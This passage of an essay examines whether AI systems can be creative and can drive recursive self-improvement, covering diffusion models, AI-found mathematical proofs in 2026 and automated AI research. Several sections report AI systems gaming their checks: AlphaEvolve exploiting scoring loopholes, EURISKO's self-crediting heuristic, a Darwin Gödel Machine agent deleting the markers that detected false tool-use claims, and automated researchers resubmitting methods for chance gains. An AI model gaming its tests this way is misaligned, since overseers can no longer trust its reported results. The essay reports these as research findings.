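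Real networks don't do this, and Kamb and Ganguli trace the difference to two limitations of convolutional networks, a common type of image network. Such a network corrects each pixel using only a small patch around it, and it applies the same rule everywhere, mostly without information about where the patch is in the picture. They worked out the best correction possible under these limits and got nearly the same formula, but with patches in place of whole pictures. Each patch moves towards some patch in the training data, and neighbouring patches may move towards patches from different pictures. The result is a mosaic in which the overlapping patches have to fit together.

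Their simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. A perfect learner could produce only those two. A learner that works from patches of three pixels by three can produce any pattern in which every pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. Horizontal stripes at least two pixels thick satisfy this rule, and if the top edge of the picture wraps round to the bottom, there are nearly 4.9 million such striped patterns on a square of 32 pixels by 32.

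Kamb and Ganguli then compared the theory with trained networks, using small pictures of handwritten digits, clothes, faces and everyday objects. They gave the formula and the network the same starting noise and checked whether both produced the same picture. They adjusted only the size of the patches, which shrinks as the picture gets clearer. The median *r*² was about 0.9 or better, where 1 is a perfect match. The theory also predicted some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. In the last stages the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of a picture develops without information about how many legs are elsewhere.

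The match was weaker, at 0.77, for a network with *attention*, a mechanism that lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. That was still much better than the 0.48 for a theory of pure copying. This network often seemed to turn the mosaic into a single recognisable object. Most current image generators and language models rely on attention, but Kamb and Ganguli leave a full theory of it to future work.

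Artem Lukoianov and colleagues later questioned part of the explanation in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics* (2025). They argued that networks concentrate on small patches mainly because nearby pixels in photographs tend to be related, not because of how engineers build the networks. Their own formula, based on these relationships, matched trained networks better.

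The word "mosaic" is also misleading because not every piece has an identifiable source. In 2023 Zahra Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two networks on separate collections of faces with no picture in common. Once the collections were large enough, both networks produced almost the same new face from the same noise. That face therefore can't have been a copy of any one training picture. The networks had apparently learned the same general regularities.

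So the charge of recombination is roughly true of these simple image generators, but nearly all the pictures they can make are absent from their training data. Recombination is also less restrictive than it sounds, because every processor is an arrangement of familiar components. The image generators have no way to tell that trousers shouldn't have three legs, but a machine that designs processors can use a test to make that kind of judgement.

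### Deutsch on explanations

David Deutsch has a different reason for thinking that today's systems aren't creative. Following Karl Popper, he holds that knowledge grows when people notice a problem, guess at an explanation, and then criticise and test the guess, and that no method can extract the explanation from data. Even a child learning from an adult has to guess what the adult is trying to do, and Deutsch thinks creativity first evolved to make such guesses.

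Deutsch has no doubt that a computer could do the same. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview from September 2025, he says that the brain has exactly the same computing power as a universal Turing machine, and so does the hardware that runs a chess program or a language model. He says only the program is different, and nobody yet understands, even in principle, what kind of program would be creative. He finds language models very useful and says they help him write perhaps twice as fast, but he considers the direction of their progress "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to general intelligence.

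Deutsch may be right that data never dictate an explanation, but a network trained on data can still make guesses. Programs already guess at solutions, test them and discard the failures. He could reply that people have chosen the problem and the test. He gives the example of a gardener who has no fixed idea of what the garden should be and works it out while gardening. The gardener does differ from a system that only tries to raise a score, though engineers who want a faster processor have already chosen their goal.

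Deutsch said on the podcast that a sign of progress would be a book or paper, rather than anything in a machine. It would explain what general intelligence is and why a program with certain properties would have it. This seems too strict as a requirement for *building* a creative system, since evolution produced creative people without any theory of creativity.

Deutsch gave a different answer later that month. At a meeting that SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates to 24 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked him to suppose that a future model, "GPT-8", solved quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum mechanics with Einstein's theory of gravity, and could explain why it had chosen the problem and how it had solved it. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts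 with having your own story*, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence.

The two answers are compatible if a theory would show that general intelligence was coming and Altman's test would show that it had been achieved. But the second answer is a big concession, because it lets a machine's work count even if nobody understands how the machine does it. The model's story about its motives would be weaker evidence than the physics, since a language model can write a plausible story whether or not it is true. In December 2025 Deutsch still thought that the field was "nowhere near" general intelligence and that existing language models were not the way to reach it, as he told Colwell (2025) in *David Deutsch*.

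Deutsch also doubts that creative machines would set off an intelligence explosion. He regards them as people, and says that a human can use a fast computer just as well as they can. But a creative program would think faster if it ran on a faster computer, while a person who uses one still thinks at the same speed. He is more convincing when he says that some research can't be hurried, because an astronomer who needs three years of satellite data has to wait three years.

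Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested testing whether a model with only the evidence available to Einstein could discover relativity. This test doesn't depend on a machine's account of itself. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, reports that today's models probably couldn't do it. Hardly any physicist could either, so a model might fail and still be a very good engineer. The test would also be hard to run because current models have read many explanations of relativity. Researchers would have to train a new model entirely on text from before Einstein's discovery, and there is far less of that.

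## What original work have AI systems produced?

Open problems avoid the difficulty with Hassabis's test, because their answers can't be in a model's training data. In 2026 AI systems apparently solved hundreds of open problems, nearly all of them in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. There is less evidence from other fields, and people disagree about what it shows.

### From Go to matrix multiplication

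AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to commentators. One of AlphaGo's networks estimated the chance of a human playing it at about 1 in 10,000, and AlphaGo won the game. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game was about as unlikely by the same measure, and he won that game.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch produced new mathematics. In the card game Set, each card has four features, and players look for three cards that are all the same or all different on each feature. Mathematicians ask how many cards can be laid out without any such trio. For cards with eight features, the record was 496. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes et al., 2023) reports that FunSearch found a layout of 512, using a program that a language model had written.

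AlphaEvolve, its successor, works on longer programs. Novikov, Vũ, Eisenberger and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop:

1. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator, which is a second program that scores any version of the first.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some earlier versions from its records and shows them to a language model with their scores.
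3. The model proposes changes.
4. The evaluator runs the changed program and scores it.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the promising versions, including some that are merely different, and goes back to step 2.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices by the textbook method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. A 4×4 matrix can be treated as a 2×2 matrix of 2×2 blocks, so applying his method to the blocks and again within them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48, using complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1. For matrices with about a million rows, nesting the new method ten times takes about 19% fewer multiplications than Strassen's method.

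AlphaEvolve's method was an improvement only among methods that can be nested by applying them to blocks. Abraham Waksman had published a method with only 46 multiplications in 1970, but it can't be nested because it relies on *xy* being equal to *yx*, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025) have since shown, in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, that the complex numbers were unnecessary.

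The quality of the loop's results is limited by the quality of its evaluator. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. It often matched the best known result and sometimes beat it. But when a scoring program had a loophole, AlphaEvolve tended to exploit it instead of solving the problem.

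### Known answers and open problems

The research institute Epoch AI runs tests of both kinds. Its FrontierMath benchmark consists of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote for it, with the top tier at research level. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of that tier, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). These problems have known answers, so a correct solution is new only to the model.

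Some problems fall in between. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, made up of ten problems they had already solved. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), at least a couple of these had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them.

Epoch AI tested models on open problems posed by Paul Erdős, who left many hundreds of them. Some are easy and nobody had bothered with them, so a count of "Erdős problems solved by AI" means little. Epoch therefore asked Thomas Bloom, who catalogues the problems, to choose the most interesting and difficult of the 652 still open, and he chose 68. The model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Epoch's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models, each with one attempt per problem and a $300 budget per attempt.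 GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and the other four solved none.

Epoch also made less systematic attempts with Astra, often with larger budgets. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems for more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, with most of the money spent on failed attempts. It solved one problem in all six attempts, for as little as $47, while 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems produced nothing.

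One of the five, Erdős's problem 1, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections add up to the same total. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of *n* such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this in two of four attempts.

The gap between 97.6% and 3% exaggerates the difference between known and open problems, because Lean makes the second test much harder. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved another Erdős conjecture, about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the written version could cite. Still, Astra usually failed even with a budget of $300, which is generous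 by the standards of most tests.

The 3% figure soon looked out of date as a measure of what AI could do. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these solutions came from a single release, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, in which OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many of the manuscripts had Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

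Novelty is harder to check than correctness. In August OpenAI announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a paper in which each result solves a long-standing problem or makes substantial progress on one. OpenAI put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Experts who read the paper told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A Lean check wouldn't catch this because it doesn't trace where ideas came from.

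### Three Millennium problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems. Mathematicians had solved one before 2026. AI systems then produced results on three of the others.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize question is whether, under these equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed somewhere in a finite time. In September OpenAI announced a proof that the speed can become infinite, at least if a smooth outside force pushes the fluid, which the prize rules allow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents (copies of a model that can use tools and message each other) found the proof within 88 hours of the project's start. Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean. Quanta Magazine's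 *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an estimate that the computing cost several million dollars.

A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean code and the paper don't match. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The proof in the paper may therefore be one that no computer has checked.

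The second problem is about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. Half of the problem is to prove that the theory makes mathematical sense, and OpenAI said in October that a model had done so. Five outside physicists checked that the Lean code addressed the right question and accepted the result. When Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* came out, OpenAI had not released the 1,147-page written proof, which the committee did "not claim to fully understand". The other half, about the masses of particles, remains open.

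The third is the Riemann hypothesis, which Koellner used in 2018 as an example of an unsolved problem. If it is true, the prime numbers stray from their expected frequency as little as possible. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Claude, Anthropic's model.

Lean users checked it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes four checks:

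1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same proof file.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end was exactly the statement in Mathlib.
4. Several proof checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with their own proof, which relies on set theory, that they can't accept a false one.

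The third check matters because Lean will accept a valid proof even if it proves the wrong statement. The communities also ran the checkers on an exported copy of the proof, so that malicious code in the original couldn't interfere.

Five days later, Anthropic staff used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo checked the short version and found no errors. He is also writing an account of the ideas for human readers, with help from three AI systems. His draft of 22 November was 265 pages long and still had gaps.

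| Result in 2026 | What outsiders have checked | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (September) | Hansen's team thinks the Lean code contains a solution | A Lean check of the proof in the paper |
| Yang–Mills theory makes sense (October) | Five physicists accept the Lean proof | The written proof; the half about masses |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Lean users and several independent checkers accept it | A complete account that people can follow |
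| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (November) | Nothing yet | A file of numerical data that the proof needs |

The last row is a 79-page paper by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that they have promised to release the file. None of these results has won a prize. The Clay Institute requires two years in print and general acceptance by mathematicians, and its president told BBC News that the rules came from "a pre-AI era", as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports.

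Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the Riemann result is not a proof, because a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight. This is a reasonable account of what mathematicians want, since many of them had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true and were hoping to find out why. But an unintelligible proof can still be correct and original.

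### How much did people do?

People posed all of these problems and often chose the approach too. OpenAI's staff started their project after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They told some groups of agents to try to prove that fluids stay smooth and others to try to disprove it. When a smaller group solved a related problem about fluids without friction, the staff moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them that solution. They also used another AI tool to collect each group's best ideas and share them among the groups. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) stresses that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together.

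The key idea was also older. Luis Martínez-Zoroa and Diego Córdoba had developed a way of building a singularity, a point of infinite speed, from an endless series of layers. The force on each layer is smooth, but the combined force may not be, and the prize problem requires the combined force to be smooth. The agents found a way to keep it smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. The Yang–Mills proof similarly builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s.

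For the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me". Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* adds his warning that his own summary of Claude's part might make no sense. Claude seems to have done more than carry out his ideas.

In Boden's terms, there is now good evidence that AI systems can combine ideas and explore within an accepted way of thinking. Language models may have their biggest advantage in combination, because they were trained on far more papers than any mathematician has read. The evidence for transformation is weaker. Several results overturned what experts believed, but disproving a conjecture doesn't change the rules of mathematics. Martínez-Zoroa did something closer to transformation when he worked on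 the fluid equations without the computer simulations that most of his field relied on. The Riemann proof may contain a new way of thinking, but this can't be judged until someone understands the proof.

These results used automatic checking in different ways. AlphaEvolve needs its evaluator at every step. The Navier–Stokes agents apparently found their argument first, and Astra translated it into Lean afterwards, as happened with the 18-page proof about points on a flat surface. So a model can now produce a long, correct argument without a computer approving each line. The companies have disclosed little about their attempts, as Epoch complains, so nobody outside them knows how many wrong arguments a model produces for each correct one. Without Lean, mathematicians would have had to read the arguments to find the wrong ones.

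### Where no computer can check

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic said Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. A group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. The New York Times covered the story under the headline *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* The discovery is no longer clear evidence of originality, although the group's statement doesn't prove that Claude used its findings.

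Buckmaster raised a similar worry about the Navier–Stokes proof, because he and Alpöge had kept drafts of related work in one of OpenAI's tools. A problem can be publicly open while a user's chat history contains part of the solution. OpenAI says that its researchers and agents saw none of the drafts before publication and that the proofs differ significantly. It first said it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from Buckmaster and Alpöge's use of the tool had helped to improve its models, but an internal investigation later concluded that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system.

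Controlled experiments avoid some of these disputes. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers to propose a project on language models, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose projects on the same topics. After another program rewrote all the proposals in one style, 79 researchers scored them without knowing who had written them. On a scale of 1 to 10, the AI's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The 49 researchers may not have offered their best ideas. Most thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43% of their own ideas.

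In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out either an AI's idea or a human's, and each spent more than 100 hours on the project. Reviewers then scored the finished papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the AI's ideas fell much further than scores for the human ones, including on novelty, and on many measures the human ideas ended up ahead. With only 43 projects, the final order is uncertain, but reviewers had clearly overrated the AI's ideas before they were carried out. Reviewers' first impressions, which most studies of machine creativity measure, were a poor substitute for trying the ideas out.

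Psychologists' tests of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different ideas, are even further from invention. In one, people name ten nouns that are as different in meaning as possible, and a program measures how far apart they are. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compares several models with 100,000 people. The best model beat the average person, but the more creative half of the people scored higher on average than every model, and the top tenth scored higher still. In *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models peaked?*, Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025) tested 14 models on this task and on thinking of unusual uses for everyday objects. On the second task, the models again beat the average person, but only 0.28% of their answers reached the level of the top tenth of human answers.

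All these models are well behind those of late 2026, and the tests are a weak guide to creative ability. Someone could presumably do well on the first test by picking nouns at random from a dictionary, which would not show that they could design a processor.

A model's ideas tend to resemble one another. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, had 293 people write very short stories. Some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, some for up to five, and some got no help. Readers rated the stories of those with up to five ideas about 8% more novel than the unaided ones, and the least creative writers gained most. But the stories written with help were more similar to one another than those written without it.

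Si and colleagues had the same problem when they had Claude generate 4,000 ideas on each topic and only about 200 were distinct. Running more copies of a model therefore doesn't proportionately increase the number of distinct ideas to test. OpenAI's staff told their groups of agents to explore different approaches, and AlphaEvolve keeps some programs because they are unusual, even when they score lower.

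## Can AI systems do the creative part of building better AI?

An intelligence explosion requires invention in the design of AI systems, with each improvement leading to another. A machine that settled famous conjectures but couldn't improve on its own design would not start one. In experiments published in 2026, AI systems did nearly all the practical work of AI research and improved other models when they had a score to raise. They did badly when they had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer.

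### When do improvements compound?

The amplification premise depends on the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers calls the most crucial assumption in his argument. Under this thesis, if one machine is 10% more intelligent than another, the best machine it can design is also 10% more intelligent than the best the other can design.

Chalmers considers how this might fail. A 10% gain might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. If the first designer has an invented score of 100, the two series run as follows:

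| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 5 | 161.1 | 120.6 |
| 10 | 259.4 | 121.3 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

The second series never reaches 122, however many generations follow. Growth levels off whenever the gains add up to a finite total, as 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … does. If the gains are instead 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%, … (10% divided by the number of the generation), their sum has no limit, so intelligence keeps growing. But a hundredfold increase would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations. An explosion therefore needs gains that hardly shrink until machines are far more intelligent than people.

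Chalmers thinks diminishing returns may be the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he expects the thesis to hold. He points out that Turing was not enormously more capable than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing important. This example is weaker than it looks, because Turing built on other people's mathematics and many equally clever people designed nothing important either.

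A teacher who heard Chalmers speak at Berkeley parodied Good's argument. Suppose we train a "superteacher" who teaches better than anyone alive. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Chalmers replies that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the limits of the brain will probably bring diminishing returns. The reply is sensible, but it means that Good's argument also needs evidence about how much an improvement in the designer improves the designs.

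Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites economists' estimate that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each doubling got harder even though researchers had better computers to help them. But the doublings continued for decades because the number of researchers grew, and copying a program is much faster than training an engineer.

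Design ability may also not increase with intelligence. A machine could get better at examinations without getting better at choosing experiments. Chalmers's version of the argument, which relies on a single self-amplifying capacity, avoids this problem by measuring design ability directly, but someone still has to show that such a capacity exists and amplifies itself.

Drew McDermott used complexity theory against the argument in his 2012 response to Chalmers. He defined an extendible method as one whose successive versions can quickly solve larger and larger cases of a hard class of problems. If P and NP are different, no such method exists. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon replied in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) that an explosion doesn't require such a method, because a program only has to improve until it vastly outperforms people. Chalmers adds that his argument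 uses extendible methods only to get slightly past the human level, and that he expects the more intelligent machines to find new methods from there.

He distinguishes two ways of finding them. In "hill-climbing", a designer makes small changes and keeps those that help, but can end up with a design that no small change improves. In "hill-leaping", the designer sees a promising design some distance away and goes straight to it. Machines that could only climb might still improve a great deal, but they could get stuck.

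### AM, EURISKO and the "bootstrap fallacy"

Douglas Lenat's program AM (1976) searched for interesting concepts in mathematics. It started with about a hundred concepts, mostly about sets, and about 250 heuristics. One heuristic was to examine extreme cases. AM sorted numbers by how many divisors they had, examined those with very few, and so arrived at the prime numbers.

AM later stopped producing interesting ideas. Lenat blamed its heuristics, which worked better for sets than for numbers. AM couldn't replace them, so he built EURISKO, which treated heuristics as concepts it could change. In 1981 EURISKO designed a fleet for a national tournament of *Traveller*, a game of space battles, and won. It won again the next year, after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat had steered the program and sorted through its results, and he claimed about 60% of the credit. EURISKO also produced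 a heuristic that earned a high rating by listing itself as a discoverer whenever another heuristic found something good.

EURISKO also stalled. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and John Seely Brown traced AM's early success to Lisp, the programming language it used to store concepts. In Lisp, a very short program tests whether two lists are identical. Removing one step produces a test for whether they have the same length, which took AM from lists to numbers. Small changes to such short programs often produced meaningful mathematical concepts. Heuristics needed longer programs, and small changes to those mostly produced nonsense.

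According to Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, failures like these led many AI researchers to call the idea of a machine that improves itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall gives three arguments on their side:

1. Chimpanzees are intelligent and can learn, but will never build even a chimp-level AI. People may have a similar ceiling, only higher.
2. Every self-improving program that anyone had tried had stalled.
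3. Anything that learns quickly has to favour some ideas over others, which stops it from learning whatever it is biased against.

Hall nevertheless concludes that unlimited improvement is possible, because science as a whole has no obvious ceiling. A scientist may get stuck with the wrong bias, but other scientists have different biases, and eventually one of them fits the problem. A community of machines, each as capable as a research scientist, could do the same. This answers the first and third arguments fairly well, provided the machines differ from one another, since copies of one model share its biases.

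Hall also thought that early human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers", because automatic programming was one of AI's least developed fields. It has since become one of the most successful, and it removes the obstacle that stopped EURISKO, because the changes a language model proposes to a long program usually make sense.

### Proving an improvement or testing it

A program that rewrites itself needs some way to tell whether a change is an improvement. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he described in 2003, demands a proof. It works as follows:

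1. The machine starts with a program for its task, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms describing its hardware, its own code, its surroundings and its goal.
2. While it works, it looks for a proof that some change to its code would earn more reward than leaving the code alone and continuing to search.
3. When it finds one, it makes the change. It may even rewrite the program that searches for proofs.

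The comparison in step 2 allows for the possibility that waiting would lead to a better change, so the machine never makes a change that, according to its axioms, it would do better to postpone. But it has to ignore any change it can't prove to be an improvement, and Gödel's theorem ensures that there are some improvements it can't prove. The difficulty is much worse in practice, because nobody knows how to prove in advance that the next larger network will do better. Engineers train larger networks because larger ones have done better in tests. In 2012 Chalmers was "given pause" by how far the implementation of Gödel machines lagged behind the theory.

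The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, replaces the proof with a test. It keeps an archive of coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the software that directs it. The system picks an agent, gives it a record of its failures, and has it rewrite its own software to produce a new agent. If the new agent works, it goes into the archive with its test score. Agents with low scores can stay, because one of their descendants may score well.

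After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test that uses several programming languages. The agents had invented better tools for editing files and begun to generate several solutions and choose between them. When Zhang's team kept the original agent as the designer throughout, scores rose less. This is some evidence for the proportionality thesis, since agents that were better at coding also seemed better at improving agents.

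The language model never changed, however. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that parts of the search process stayed fixed too. The agents were learning to make better use of a model that people had trained. Agents can also cheat on tests. When the team asked for an agent that would stop claiming to have run tools it hadn't run, one agent removed the markers that the team's software used to detect such claims. It got a perfect score without solving the problem, rather like EURISKO's credit-stealing heuristic.

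*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a model revising its own answer to a model carrying out AI research. Only the research end of this range could lead to new kinds of model.

### Research with a score to raise

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used copies of Claude Opus 4.8 as researchers to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. Five copies worked in parallel on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each copy read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote the code, and trained a model for about half an hour. A separate program then scored the result on three to five tests, and the copies shared their findings.

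The score was the geometric mean of the improvement on each test. A method that closed 80% of the gap to a perfect score on one test and 20% on another would get √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40%, and a method that failed to improve on even one of the tests would get zero. The copies couldn't see the test questions or train the small models on answers from a stronger model.

The top-scoring method for each of the ten behaviours also beat the untrained model on another test that the copies didn't know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the behaviours, 28 experienced researchers had also proposed methods, taking up to eight hours each. The automated researchers beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favoured the automated researchers, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the best automated method was the best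 of about 150. But running 150 attempts cheaply is itself an advantage of software. Each automated researcher cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the AI choose the direction of 30 others. Surprisingly, both groups did about equally well. Once people have set the problem and the tests, they may no longer need to suggest methods.

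Most of those methods were not very original. For flattery, 98% relied on the same basic technique, which was already prominent in the literature. When the team accepted only proposals that another model rated as novel, the winning methods got higher novelty ratings from that model than the human ones did. But originality didn't reliably improve results. In open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, the novel method did much better than the usual one at preventing power-seeking but worse at preventing flattery.

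One experiment came closer to Good's chain of designers. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable by Epoch AI's index. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score for good behaviour to 65%. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. But the experiment aimed only to improve the stronger model's behaviour, and starting an intelligence explosion would have required making that model more capable.

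### Research without one

Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and access to the web and powerful processors. The original authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference paper.

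The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed crashing computers and wrote complete papers. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But both papers got clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The original authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents then tested these ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked sets of data and gave up on them too soon. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches in fourteen hours, decided that none worked, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no such method could exist. One of the original authors called this "proof by example".

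Other AI models reviewed the drafts and found many of the same faults as the human reviewers, but listed them among dozens of minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. In Chalmers's terms, they kept hill-climbing on drafts that weren't worth improving. Neither agent started again, although both had the tools to do so and finished with more than half of their money unspent.

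Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw most of the same failures. They also made a small attempt at what an intelligence explosion requires, by asking a newer model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the software that directed the agents. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and none of the changes seemed to fix the main problems.

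Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The team acknowledges that some of its members were publicly sceptical of runaway self-improvement before they began. The team couldn't test the strongest model available because Anthropic had limited its abilities in AI research. A stronger model might do much better, but a lack of time or money doesn't easily explain the results.

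### What people still do

Together these studies suggest that machines can now carry out much of AI research and often supply ideas for solving a given problem. People still choose most of the questions. In both studies they decided what the agents should work on, and in the first they also chose and checked the tests. The choice of tests mattered because when the automated researchers had only one test to improve on, their methods didn't work well outside it.

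People also still judge most results themselves, except where they have already turned their judgement into a reliable test. Even then, someone has to watch for cheating, which Chen and colleagues caught in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an automated researcher resubmitted the same method, which could score higher by chance. The models that reviewed the NeurIPS-style papers might eventually replace human judges, but nobody knows whether they would recognise a good paper. They correctly rejected every final draft, but all the drafts were bad.

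Kirgis and his colleagues disagree about whether to call the failure a lack of creativity or of judgement. The two are hard to separate in research, because a new idea is of little use to a designer who drops it after one bad experiment or who can't tell that the current idea has failed.

How much this matters depends on how AI progress happens. If most of it comes from raising measurable scores, such as training speed, machines can already do much of the creative work. If progress depends on occasional new ideas about what to build and how to measure it, they can't yet. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know which is closer to the truth.

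The companies' evidence doesn't settle the question. In a June 2026 post, *When AI Builds Itself*, Anthropic cited Claude's rising success rate in open-ended programming sessions, but a language model had judged which sessions succeeded. In July OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that this claim doesn't appear in Sol's system card, the 81-page document in which OpenAI describes its tests of the model. Both companies have commercial reasons to report progress, and neither claim shows that a model can choose a good research question.

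### How strong is the feedback?

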